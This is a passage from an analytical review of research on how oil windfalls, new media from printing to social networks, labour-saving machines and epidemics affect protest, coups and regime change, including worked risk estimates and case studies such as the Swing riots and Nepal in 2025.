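Haber and Menaldo's result has two further weaknesses. First, Caselli and Tesei point out that Haber and Menaldo's measure of oil income depends partly on production, which politics can change. In late 1978, for example, striking oil workers cut most of Iran's exports shortly before the shah fell, so the lost income was partly a result of the revolution. Second, one type of model uses only countries with at least one transition. In Wright and colleagues' data, that removes 26 of the 114 countries, many of them in the Middle East and North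 Africa, where oil income varies most and autocracies are most stable.

In *Oil Price Shocks, Income, and Democracy*, Brückner, Ciccone and Tesei go further than Haber and Menaldo and find that oil booms help democracy. For 1960 to 2007, they multiplied changes in the world oil price by each country's net oil exports as a share of its economy. An autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy averaged about 3% a year, and each percentage point of growth caused by higher oil prices raised it by about 0.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.1 to 0.6).

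This seems to contradict Brückner and Ciccone's finding that droughts favour democracy in African autocracies. But Brückner and colleagues point out that a rise in the oil price affects income for longer than a drought does, and lasting prosperity may increase demand for political rights.

The timing of the nationalisations cannot explain why Brückner and colleagues disagree with Andersen and Ross, because the positive effect on democracy also appears after 1987. The effect also appears among oil exporters alone. Caselli and Tesei offer another explanation. The countries that depend most on oil are often entrenched autocracies, which a boom hardly changes. If a boom makes milder autocracies with less oil more repressive, the big exporters will appear to move towards democracy by comparison. But this requires a boom to do more political damage in the countries where it brings in less money.

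The disputed effects are also small. Brückner and colleagues estimate that the long-run effect on the Polity score is ten times the immediate one, but this relies on the same assumption of endlessly rising income that inflates Caselli and Tesei's figures. Brückner and colleagues' direct estimates, three to ten years after a price rise, are only two to three times the immediate effect. Even in the most oil-dependent country in their data, where net oil exports were 18% of the economy, a doubling of the price would raise the score by about 0.6 points. Caselli and Tesei's estimates imply that a doubling would lower a weak autocracy's score by about one point at most. Neither change would move most countries from one type of regime to another.

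### Oil and coups

Nordvik (2019), in *Does Oil Promote or Prevent Coups?*, offers a reason why earlier studies found no link between oil and coups. He found that rises in the oil price made coups more likely in countries with mostly onshore oil and less likely in those with mostly offshore oil.

Oil on land probably raises the risk of a coup more than offshore oil does because it leads to a larger army. Wells on land need protection from rebels and neighbours, so the ruler builds up his forces, and a large army can turn against him. Offshore platforms are harder to attack and give him less reason to expand the army.

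Averaging onshore and offshore producers together could hide the whole effect. Suppose the yearly coup risk is 2% in every oil state, and a boom raises it to 3% where the oil is onshore and cuts it to 1% where it is offshore. With equal numbers of each, the average multiplier is one, which would give the wrong forecast for every country. Cassidy's failure to find any effect on coup attempts is therefore consistent with Nordvik's result.

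Nordvik's finding is harder to reconcile with Wright and colleagues' suggestion that military spending deters coups. The results may differ partly because the studies count different events. A coup need not end the regime, so oil could cause more coups and still make regimes last longer. The effect of military spending may also depend on whether it goes to more soldiers or to better pay for existing ones.

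In *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation*, Tesei, Andersen and Nordvik found in 132 countries that windfalls intensified conflict where oil was mainly onshore and reduced it where oil was mainly offshore. They argue that rebels can loot onshore wells to pay for fighting, whereas offshore income strengthens only the government. This may help explain why, as *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) describes, oil-rich autocrats often face violent challenges but easily suppress other pressure for change.

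### What decides the direction of the effect

The effect of an oil windfall depends most on the regime in place when the money arrives. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries that found oil with weighted averages of similar countries that did not. Most became less democratic in the long run, but countries that were already highly democratic did not. Norway is the usual example, and Caselli and Tesei suggest in VoxEU's *Oil and democracy* that good careers outside politics make its leaders less desperate to keep office. A forecaster should therefore keep the estimated risk of breakdown roughly unchanged when an established democracy strikes oil. In an autocracy, a windfall that goes to the state justifies a lower estimate of the risk that rival autocrats will take over.

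A windfall strengthens whoever controls the revenue. Oil did little for rulers while foreign companies kept the profits, and it can finance rebels who hold the wells. Cassidy found that oil weakens the capacity to tax, so a ruler who controls the income may become dependent on it. Krishnarajan found that resource income protects autocrats during recessions, but this protection lasts only as long as the income. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* argues that the political effect of oil reverses when output falls.

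The effect of a windfall should also depend on how many people are needed to produce the income. Oil needs few workers, so a ruler can lose the cooperation of most of the population and still collect the revenue. Caselli and Tesei therefore expected stronger effects from commodities that an elite can easily control, such as minerals and coffee, than from widely grown crops. But in the average autocracy, the estimated effect was more than four times as large for widely grown crops and other dispersed goods, though this figure is imprecise.

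Individual cases are no clearer. Coffee needs many pickers, but when its price soared in the 1970s, El Salvador's military-backed government rigged the 1977 presidential election and its forces attacked the protesters, killing as many as fifty. Iran had few oil workers, but their strike badly weakened the shah. Workers' ability to stop production together may matter more than their number. Income that required almost no workers, as income from advanced AI might, would remove the threat of a strike.

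## New communication technologies and regime change

New communication technologies can help a government's opponents organise protests, especially during an economic slump or after a disputed election. Researchers have measured this effect fairly well in Africa and Russia. They have much less evidence that new media lead to the removal of leaders, and almost none that they lead to lasting regime change. Governments learn to use the same technologies for propaganda and surveillance, so opponents may lose their early advantage.

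### How a medium changes the balance

The size of a protest depends on how many people dislike the government and how many of those take part. In a city of *P* people, the number of protesters is

*N* = *P* × *d* × *q*

where *d* is the share of people who are dissatisfied and *q* is the share of the dissatisfied who turn out. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, describe two ways that social media can raise *N*. News that state television leaves out can raise *d*. Messages between users can raise *q*, because they tell people where to meet and show them that their friends will be there.

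Protest turnout can jump even if nobody changes their opinion. Suppose 1,000 people in a town oppose the government, and each will march only if at least 300 others do. If each knows the plans of only a dozen friends, they all stay home. If an online page shows that 400 people have promised to come, the rest have a reason to join them.

A government can use the same medium to lower both shares. Propaganda and entertainment can lower *d*, and surveillance can lower *q* by making protest riskier. The two shares can also move in opposite directions, so a government can become more popular and still face a bigger crowd. In a city of 100,000 where 20% are dissatisfied and 1% of those turn out, there are 200 protesters. If a new network cuts dissatisfaction to 18% but doubles turnout to 2%, there are 360.

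### Printing and the Reformation

The Catholic Church was one of the first big customers for printing. After Johann Gutenberg invented his press in Mainz around 1450, the Church ordered indulgences, papal decrees and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. Sixty of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press by 1500, and the price of books eventually fell by about 85%.

The Church's critics then made better use of the printing press. Martin Luther's 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. Pamphlets were usually about eight pages long, and people read them aloud to neighbours who could not read. Transport was expensive, so printers usually reprinted popular works locally instead of shipping them. This made copies easiest to get in or near a city with a press.

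Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested whether cities with a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. In a raw comparison across Europe, cities with a press were slightly less likely to convert, though the difference could be chance. Printers had settled in large cities, so Rubin controlled for population and other features of each city, including its distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where the reformers Luther and Zwingli worked. He also used distance from Mainz as an instrument, because printing spread outwards from there.

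By this estimate, a press raised a city's chance of being Protestant by 52.1 percentage points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. The published version, Rubin (2014), gives a minimum of 29 points for 1600. The effect lasted for generations but nearly halved in 70 years. Rubin suggests that politics and the spread of presses to other cities mattered more later in the century. Several Austrian cities that had become Protestant by 1560 were Catholic again by 1600, and Cologne, one of the largest printing centres, rejected the Reformation.

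The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Among German-speaking cities, 43% of those that produced a religious pamphlet before 1530 converted, compared with 30% of the others. The 52-point estimate is four times that gap, and it depends on the assumption that distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing. This may not hold, because cities near Mainz also lay in the politically divided Holy Roman Empire, where reformers could find protection more easily than in Spain or France. Rubin reduces this problem by controlling for differences between countries and between regions of the Empire.

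Competition among printers seems to have helped the reformers too. *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), a research summary from Naked Capitalism, covers more than 190 cities and towns, 55 of which had printing before 1517. Places with more printing firms later produced more Protestant works, even after accounting for the amount and subjects of their earlier printing. A bishop or prince could control one printer more easily than several competing ones.

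Rubin measures a city's religion, not whether its government fell. But cities that accepted the Reformation usually stripped the clergy of their privileges and took the Church's property. In many of them the city council led the change, so the press helped local rulers against a more distant authority as well as subjects against their rulers.

### Radio and television

Listeners cannot talk to one another over the radio, so its effect depends mainly on who controls the transmitters. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares areas with different access to radio. While the Weimar government broadcast political news in its own favour, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in areas with access. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the broadcasts became pro-Nazi, and radio helped the Nazis in the campaign for the last competitive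 election, held that March.

The reversal is good evidence that the content of the broadcasts mattered. Lasting political differences between areas with and without radio could not explain why the effect changed direction when control of the broadcasts changed. The timing also shows that radio worked against Hitler's party before he took office and helped him tighten his hold on power afterwards.

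West German television seems to have helped the communist rulers of East Germany, even though foreign broadcasts were harder for a government to control. Hills and distance kept the broadcasts out of most of the Dresden district. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller 2009) uses a secret government survey of 3,564 people, mostly young, from late 1988 and early 1989. In Dresden, 64% never watched West German television, compared with 2% in the other seven districts, where 65% watched daily.

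Viewers and non-viewers reported about the same support for the regime, but people who disliked the regime may have been more eager to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore used living outside Dresden as an instrument for watching. Television raised agreement with three statements, about Marxism-Leninism, attachment to East Germany and the way the country was run, by about a fifth to a quarter of a step on a four-point scale. They report this as an increase of 11% to 15%, but it is about 7% to 9% with the answers numbered from one to four, as in their tables, so the effect in steps is the safer figure.

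The most likely reason is entertainment. Western television raised East Germans' satisfaction with how they could spend their free time by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. It may also have made them slightly less attached to West Germany, perhaps by showing them crime and unemployment there, but that result could be due to chance.

Kern and Hainmueller had only one district without a television signal, Dresden, so anything else that made people there unhappy in 1988 would look like an effect of television. They found that Dresden resembled the other districts in housing, health care and industry, and that it had voted similarly in 1946. These similarities make a hidden difference less likely but do not rule out a recent local grievance.

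The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, less than a year after the survey. Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015) describes a study of 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990, based on police and secret-police records. Counties with Western television were no more or less likely to have protests than similar counties without it. Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff, in *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, similarly found no evidence that an American-backed radio station in Berlin had spread the uprising of June 1953, although observers on both sides had blamed or credited the station. Social ties probably mattered more than Western broadcasts.

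### Mobile phones in Africa

Phones, unlike radio and television, let a government's opponents contact one another. In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Manacorda and Tesei studied protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012, when basic phones for calls and texts spread quickly. Phone companies build first in places such as cities, where protests are also more common, so Manacorda and Tesei used lightning as an instrument for coverage. Lightning damages phone equipment and slows the spread of coverage. It had no link to protests before phones arrived, which supports the assumption that it affected protests only through coverage.

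Mobile phones led to more protest only during economic downturns. When growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8% to 23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none, according to *Liberation Technology*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of the study. This pattern fits the argument that people have less to lose by protesting in a slump. The effect was stronger in cities, in non-democracies and where the state controlled the traditional media.

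The estimates vary because they use different counts of protests. The largest source uses software to read news reports, and phones could make journalists more likely to hear about a protest. But surveys of Africans about whether they had protested gave very similar results, so better reporting is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The survey results also suggest that information and coordination each account for about half of the effect.

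### Social media in Russia

In December 2011, protests over fraud in Russia's parliamentary elections surprised the government. Enikolopov and colleagues found protests in 133 of 625 cities on the first weekend after the vote. They wanted to know whether the social network VKontakte (VK) had contributed to them.

Pavel Durov founded VK in 2006, and its first users were mostly his fellow students at Saint Petersburg State University. Their friends and relatives at home also joined early, so cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years still had more users in 2011. The number of students a city sent in Durov's years is the instrument for VK use, with controls for the numbers sent several years earlier and later. It should be unrelated to politics, since only chance decided whether a city's students overlapped with Durov.

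A city with 10% more VK users was 4.6 percentage points more likely to have a protest and had 19% more protesters. That raises the chance of a protest from the average of 21% to about 26%. VK use in 2011 did not predict protests in the same cities before VK existed. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) report in *Social media and protest participation* that the results hold after they corrected mistakes in two control variables.

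VK seems to have increased protests by helping people coordinate. Support for the government was, if anything, higher in cities with more users, and weeks before the election people there were less likely to say they would protest. Yet more of them protested afterwards. VK had a greater effect in larger cities, where organising is harder, and no effect below a certain number of users. Protests were smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook, even though news of the fraud circulated on both.

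A forecaster looking only at approval of the government would therefore have expected fewer protests in the cities that actually had more. The protests failed to remove Vladimir Putin, who won the presidential election the following March.

### Mobile internet and trust in government

Faster mobile internet appears to lower approval of governments across much of the world. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined data on the spread of 3G networks with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. Approval fell as access grew, but only where the government did not censor the internet. It fell further where the government censored newspapers and television, because people there had more to learn from the internet.

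The information people got through 3G was often true. News of corruption, including the leaked Panama Papers on offshore companies, made people in areas with 3G see more corruption in their own governments. Guriev and colleagues found that 3G raised government approval in the few least corrupt countries.

The 3G result seems to conflict with the higher support for Russia's government in cities with more VK users. Cordell (2020), a *Moscow Times* report on the 3G research, names Russia as a country where the effect is especially strong, because the state controlled television much more tightly than the internet. But 3G gives access to the whole internet, while VK is one network, and its political posts were on average neutral or favourable to the government. The 3G result is also an average over many countries, so it need not hold for every network in each of them.

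The spread of 3G in Europe reduced votes for incumbent parties and helped anti-establishment populist parties, but not other opposition parties. These electoral effects are closer to the removal of a leader than anything measured in Africa or Russia, but they concern only lawful removal at an election.

### How autocracies adapt

Enikolopov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to a government that expects social media to help protesters. Such a government can censor posts about collective action or flood the network with its own messages. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts tested censorship in China by submitting their own posts to many websites. Censors were much more likely to remove posts about protests and other collective action than posts that only criticised officials. This lets people complain but makes it harder for them to organise.

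Russia's government tightened control over VK's owners and users after the protests. Durov left the company in 2014 and said he had refused to give the security service data on the organisers of Ukrainian protest groups.

The Chinese state also benefits from media that look independent. *Remote Control*, a study of how newspapers and broadcasters cover the legal system, finds that commercial media are more convincing than the old party mouthpieces but still obey the censors. Foreign news does not always hurt the government. In *Information from Abroad*, an experiment with 1,200 Chinese internet users, people who chose to read fairly positive foreign reports about other countries could end up with a better opinion of China.

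*The Internet and Political Protest in Autocracies* (2019), by Nils Weidmann and Espen Geelmuyden Rød, compares cities in autocracies. Protests were less likely to begin where more people used the internet, but once a protest had begun, the internet helped it continue and spread. The internet therefore seems to help governments in ordinary times, when they can watch and censor its users, but they lose some of that advantage when a sudden event brings people out to protest. This would explain why VK helped protesters in Russia in 2011, after electoral fraud angered people in many cities at once.

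New surveillance tools may also help governments keep that advantage. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more software, for commercial customers as well as the state. But the study measures local unrest under a secure government, so it cannot show whether facial recognition would save a government whose police or army had stopped obeying orders.

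### From protest to the fall of a government

Most of these studies compare places within a country. This makes their evidence on protest convincing, but the same comparison cannot measure effects on leader removal or regime change, because all the places share one national government. If VK had brought down Putin, for example, he would have lost power in cities with few users as well as in those with many. Comparing countries would not easily solve the problem, because new media reach most countries within a few years, and those that get them late are usually poorer or more repressive.

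If the risk of irregular removal rises in proportion to protests, full phone coverage multiplies that risk by roughly 1.08 to 1.23 in a slump. Burke's estimate implies that a five-point fall in growth multiplies the same risk by about 1.7, though the data end in 2001, before most Africans had a phone signal. Multiplying the two gives 1.8 to 2.1, so phones would add less to the risk than the slump does. The true effect of phones could be smaller, because most protests don't threaten a leader's hold on power, or larger, if phones help produce the rare crowd that soldiers refuse to disperse.

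The evidence on lasting regime change is weaker still. The Reformation is the best-measured case of a new medium helping to change institutions for decades, but its outcome was religious. In Germany, radio helped a new government consolidate its power, but many other forces were ending democracy at the same time.

### Nepal in September 2025

Nepal's government fell five days after it blocked social media. On 4 September 2025 it cut off 26 platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp, because their owners had not registered with the state. Young people were already sharing posts, many of them on TikTok, about the luxurious lives of politicians' children. TikTok had registered and stayed available. On 8 September crowds marched on parliament in Kathmandu. Police opened fire, and at least 19 people died that day.

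The government lifted the ban that night, but the killings had become a larger grievance than the ban. The next day protesters burned the parliament building, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. The army took over street security but did not claim power. Activists used Discord, a chat platform, to debate who should lead the country, and favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. The president appointed her interim prime minister on 12 September, dissolved parliament and set an election for 5 March 2026.

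Protest in Nepal led to Oli's removal within two days, but a dataset could record his resignation as regular or irregular, like that of Sri Lanka's president in 2022. His successor, Karki, was not a member of parliament, even though the constitution expects a prime minister to be one. Still, Nepal kept its constitution and planned an election, so the regime did not fall in the way East Germany's did.

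The ban's contribution is less clear. Splitting users between platforms should make organising harder, as it did in Russia, but the ban also gave millions of people the same grievance on the same day and left at least one large network open. Anger over corruption predated the ban, and protesters had recent examples abroad to copy. Governments also tend to block social media when they already fear unrest, which makes the effect of a ban hard to isolate. Many governments have blocked social media and survived, so Nepal alone is not enough to estimate by what factor a ban changes the risk of regime breakdown.

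## Rapid growth, labour-saving machines and political unrest

New technologies also affect politics by changing who earns what. A machine can raise a country's output while making many of its workers poorer, which gives a large group a reason to rebel even as the economy grows. Machines have caused riots in this way and, more recently, increased votes for radical parties, but there is little evidence that they have brought down regimes.

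### The argument that growth destabilises

Olson (1963) argued in *Rapid Economic Growth as a Destabilizing Force* that rapid growth makes countries less stable. American officials at the time widely believed that economic growth would make poor countries stable and keep them from turning communist. The American Interest (2006) calls the essay a courageous dissent that was widely read and widely criticised.

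Olson distinguished a country's wealth from how fast it grows. Fast growth moves people between jobs and places, which weakens the families and villages that used to support them in hard times. Some people become newly rich and want political influence to match. Others become poor, and may resent it more than people who have always been poor.

The losers can outnumber the winners even when average income rises. Suppose a country's total income is 100, of which the richest fifth of the population earns 40 and everyone else earns 60. If the richest fifth's income rises to 48 and everyone else's falls to 57, the economy has grown by 5%, but four people in five are 5% poorer.

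Olson expected rapid decline to be destabilising too. He warned that finding unrest in every period of fast growth would not prove his case, because something else might have caused the unrest.

Samuel Huntington made a related argument in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968). He thought that cities, schools and newspapers raise people's expectations faster than the economy can satisfy them, and that frustrated people with few chances to move up turn to politics. The result depends on institutions such as parties and parliaments:

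political instability = political participation / political institutionalisation

Huntington did not intend this as a formula for calculation, but it shows how he differs from Olson. Olson argues that the danger comes from people who lose income, while Huntington argues that even people whose incomes are rising can destabilise a country if they start making political demands before it has institutions that can handle them.

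### What the growth figures show

On average, faster growth is associated with a lower risk of coups and democratic breakdown. Treisman's estimates imply that a democracy growing at 10% a year would have a hazard of breakdown about 40% lower than one growing at 3%, and Gassebner and colleagues found that coups are more likely after slow growth.

These estimates are a weaker test of Olson's argument than they seem. Most countries grow at ordinary rates in most years, so the estimates provide little evidence about exceptionally fast growth. They also use average income, by which the economy in the example above would count as a success.

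China is strong evidence against a simple link between fast growth and regime breakdown. Its economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades from around 1980, and hundreds of millions of people moved to cities, but the Communist Party stayed in power. Iran fits Olson's argument better. An oil boom in the 1970s drew migrants into the cities and pushed up prices a few years before the 1979 revolution. But the boom had ended by then, so a slowdown could also explain the timing.

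During Britain's Industrial Revolution, the gains from growth bypassed most workers for decades. Frey, Berger and Chen report in *Political machinery* (2018) that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 14%. Working hours rose by about 20% over roughly the same period, so real hourly pay probably fell by about 5%. Economic historians still dispute the wage figures, and some estimates are more favourable to workers.

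### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

The best evidence that a machine caused unrest comes from the English countryside. In August 1830 farm workers in Kent began breaking threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. More than 3,000 riots, arson attacks and other incidents followed across 45 counties. They became known as the Swing riots, after the name "Captain Swing" that appeared on threatening letters.

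Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. Horse-powered threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive, and water-powered ones about ten times. Women and boys could operate them, so the machines created few new jobs for the men they replaced.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They located the machines using agricultural surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, then matched them to riots in 9,674 parishes. At least one riot took place in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without.

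Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would make their effect on riots look too small. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. A parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with none. Dividing the second number by the first gives about 6.4 extra riots per machine.

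That figure overstates the effect of each machine, because the records missed most of them. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of these. If the records included about one machine in nine, each recorded machine represents about nine, and each machine would have added about 0.7 riots. That is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

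Soil is a valid instrument only if it affected riots solely through the machines. Parishes with light soil had not been more prone to unrest before 1830, which supports this. But the harvest before the riots was poor, which could have hurt wheat-growing parishes most that year.

The effect of the machines depended on what else workers could do. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, it was a third as large as in the other half. It was larger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth consider both results suggestive because they could not use the soil instrument to estimate them.

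The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the authorities commuted. Caprettini and Voth also cite research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck that links the riots to the Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to more middle-class men but not to farm labourers. The working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in areas with riots, but the published article does not repeat this.

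The regime was not close to falling. The 1.9 multiplier is for a riot in a parish and does not apply to a country's risk of a coup or breakdown.

### Robots and votes

In modern democracies, workers who lose out to machines can vote against the government. Frey and colleagues asked whether industrial robots helped Donald Trump win the US presidency in 2016. They estimated each area's exposure from the industries it specialised in and the number of robots those industries added between 2011 and 2015. They then compared exposure with the change in the Republican vote share from 2012 to 2016 in 3,108 counties.

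Trump gained more where exposure to robots had risen more. With all controls included, among them differences between states, each additional robot per thousand workers went with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the Republican vote share. Using the local mix of industries in 1980 as an instrument raised the estimate to 1.3 points. A second instrument, based on robot use in Europe, gave 6.8 points, but it predicted American exposure so poorly in the full model that this figure is close to meaningless.

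Frey and colleagues used the 1.3 estimate to calculate what would have happened if robot exposure had hardly risen. They concluded that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the lower estimate.

| | Actual result | Exposure 95% lower, effect of 1.3 points | Exposure 95% lower, effect of 0.5 points |
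|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's margin in Michigan | 0.2% | −3.8% | −1.4% |
| Trump's margin in Wisconsin | 0.8% | −0.3% | 0.3% |
| Trump's margin in Pennsylvania | 0.7% | −0.01% | 0.4% |
| Trump's electoral votes | 306 | 260 | 290 |

Trump still wins under the lower estimate. The higher one only narrowly gives Pennsylvania to Clinton, and if Trump had kept that state, he would have won with 280 electoral votes even after losing Michigan and Wisconsin. The evidence that robots helped Trump is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they decided the election.

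The evidence from Europe is similar. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, estimated each person's exposure to robots from the local job market before robots spread, how easily machines could do the jobs a similar person would hold, and how fast their country was installing robots. According to Bocconi University, where the three work, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, compared with average support of about 5%.

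Dolan (2022), in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, describes a study by Anelli and colleagues of 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015. People exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right. They were also somewhat more likely to support the radical left, and they were less satisfied with democracy. The link with the radical right held when Anelli and colleagues controlled for hostility to immigrants and fear of losing status. Stanig told Dolan that exposure to automation increases both attitudes, so these controls may remove part of the real effect.

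Gallego and Kurer (2022) review the research in *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* and conclude that a large group of workers who have gained from technology supports the status quo, while workers in routine jobs have lost most and disproportionately support populist parties. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll followed British workers over time and found that skilled workers in industries adopting digital technology became more likely to vote for the party in power.

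Gallego and Kurer add that voters may blame the wrong cause for economic change. Trump barely mentioned technology in his campaign and promised to bring back mining and factory jobs that machines had largely replaced. If voters blame immigrants or trade for the effects of automation, the policies they vote for will not help them much, and their discontent may persist.

All these studies measure votes rather than democratic breakdown. Before votes for a radical party can lead to breakdown, the party has to win office, try to remove the limits on its power, and overcome the courts, voters and officials who resist. Voting out a government is also how a democracy normally deals with discontent. The farm labourers of 1830 could not do this, which may be one reason they burned barns.

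### The post-communist 1990s

Eastern Europe changed much faster than any of these, and its output collapsed at the same time. After 1989 governments freed prices, sold or closed state factories and opened their borders to trade. *The Political Economy of Protest and Patience* (Greskovits 1998) reports that the recession was deeper and longer than the Great Depression, yet democracy took root in much of the region and people protested less than Latin Americans had a decade earlier.

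Past rates of breakdown suggested that most of the new democracies would survive, though many analysts had predicted that they would fail. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia probably had incomes at which, in Przeworski and Limongi's data, 3% to 6% of democracies broke down after a year without growth. Four such years in a row imply a total risk of 11% to 22%. New democracies are more fragile than average, but most would have survived even at twice that risk.

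Greskovits attributes the calm partly to communism's legacy. Incomes were fairly equal, there were few slums full of very poor people, and the region had little recent experience of riots or coups. Angry people could vote the government out or earn money in the informal economy. Greskovits (1997), in *Crisis-proof democracy*, goes further and argues that the crisis and the reforms were making these democracies more durable.

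Governments also compensated some of the people who lost out. Hungary and Poland let unprecedented numbers of people below retirement age draw pensions between 1989 and 1996. The pensions replaced lost wages and took people out of workplaces where they could have organised strikes. The Czech Republic stayed calm too, though it did not use pensions in this way, so pensions were not the only reason for the calm.

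Democracy could also survive unrest, however, as it did in Poland in the early 1990s. *Explaining Labor Weakness in Post-Communist Europe* (Crowley, 2004) cites research that found intense protest there at the time, with strikes spreading through whole sectors of the economy.

Democracy fared worse in Russia and Belarus. In October 1993 President Boris Yeltsin ordered tanks to fire on Russia's parliament, which had resisted his attempt to dissolve it. He then introduced a constitution that gave the president far more power. Belarusians elected Alexander Lukashenko in 1994, and two years later he used a referendum to take control of parliament and the courts. In both countries an elected president weakened democracy, and the workers who had lost most never rose up against the regime.

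Latvia and Lithuania lost roughly as much of their output as Russia did but remained democracies, so the depth of the slump does not explain the difference. They had stronger parliaments and a realistic prospect of joining the European Union, which required members to be democratic. Latvia also denied automatic citizenship to most people who had settled there under Soviet rule. Many of them worked in the heavy industries that collapsed, so some of the people who lost most could not vote.

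The term "crisis-proof" looks too strong in hindsight, at least for Hungary, which V-Dem's researchers now class as an electoral autocracy. Greskovits, in *The Hollowing and Backsliding of Democracy in East Central Europe*, identifies two separate dangers, falling political participation and a return to semi-authoritarian rule. He finds that participation tends to fall more in countries that pursued free markets with little social protection. Hungary had been among the more generous countries, so its early pensions may have kept the peace in the 1990s without protecting democracy 20 years later.

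### When displacement becomes instability

When machines displace workers faster, more people are looking for work at once, and the competition can make each search longer. If machines displace 1% of workers each year and each takes two years to find another job, about 2% are out of work because of machines at any time. If machines displace 5% a year and the extra competition doubles the search to four years, the share rises to 20%. Frey and colleagues describe cases of both gradual and rapid job loss. American telephone operators and dockworkers lost their jobs gradually in the twentieth century, while factories were expanding, and most found better-paid work. When cloth-making collapsed in the English county of Northamptonshire, former weavers crowded into worse-paid farm work for decades.

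Compensating people for their losses should be easier when machines cause them than when a slump does, because there is money to pay for it. Threshing machines raised landowners' profits, and Colantone points out that firms adopting robots tend to be successful, so their profits could pay for redistribution. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs. England already had poor relief in 1830, but rising demand had strained it. Hungary and Poland, by contrast, found money for pensions during a severe slump, which suggests that political will matters as much as wealth.

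Unions can either add to political instability or reduce it. Strong unions can stop the economy, and Gassebner and colleagues found that general strikes were associated with more coups. But unions can also negotiate for their members and give them a reason to stay with moderate parties. Stanig suspects that the decline of unions partly explains why western Europeans harmed by automation turned to the radical right, though he was still collecting the data to test this when he spoke to Dolan.

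Finally, a state needs soldiers and police who will obey it. Britain sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1813. That was more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's armies in Spain and Portugal in 1808. A government that could not pay its soldiers might have lost control. Before the Industrial Revolution, rulers often banned labour-saving machines because they feared unrest. The best-known cases of machines replacing large numbers of workers therefore come from states strong enough to risk unrest, and these cases probably understate the danger to weak states.

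## Epidemics, unrest and repression

Protest usually falls during an epidemic. It may rise a year or two later, although two studies by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have conflicting findings on this. The evidence on regime change is much weaker than the evidence on protest. Epidemics have led to local violence, shifts in votes and abuses of emergency powers, but there is no good evidence that an epidemic by itself makes a coup or a democratic breakdown more likely. The danger to governments probably comes mainly from the recession a severe epidemic can cause.

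### Why protest falls first

In the formula for the size of a protest, *N* = *P* × *d* × *q*, an epidemic first lowers *q*, the share of dissatisfied people who turn out, because they fear infection or police enforce a lockdown. The dissatisfied share, *d*, may also fall if the public rallies behind the government. Once the danger passes, *q* recovers, but lost income, distrust and anger at the restrictions may have raised *d*.

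Suppose 20% of a city of 100,000 are dissatisfied and 1% of those protest, forming a crowd of 200. If turnout drops to 0.1% during the epidemic, the crowd shrinks to 20. If dissatisfaction has risen to 25% when turnout returns to normal, the crowd grows to 250.

Barrett and Chen (2021), in *Social Repercussions of Pandemics*, add that successful restrictions may cause resentment, because people who saw few deaths can conclude that the measures were excessive. Some governments also use the emergency to suppress their opponents, which reduces protest without reducing discontent.

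The Paris cholera epidemic of 1832 is the classic example of an epidemic that led to unrest. It killed 20,000 of the city's 650,000 people in a few months. Wealthy Parisians accused poorer ones of spreading cholera, while the poor suspected that somebody was poisoning them. In June the funeral of General Jean Lamarque, a popular opponent of the government who had died of cholera, turned into an uprising. Troops crushed it within two days, and King Louis-Philippe reigned until 1848.

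Some unrest after an epidemic may be protest that people had postponed. *Epidemics Are Often Followed by Unrest* (Neuroscience News) reports Massimo Morelli and Roberto Censolo's argument that an epidemic displaces existing conflicts, such as the yellow-vest protests in France, but that these may return more aggressively afterwards.

### Two estimates of the effect on unrest

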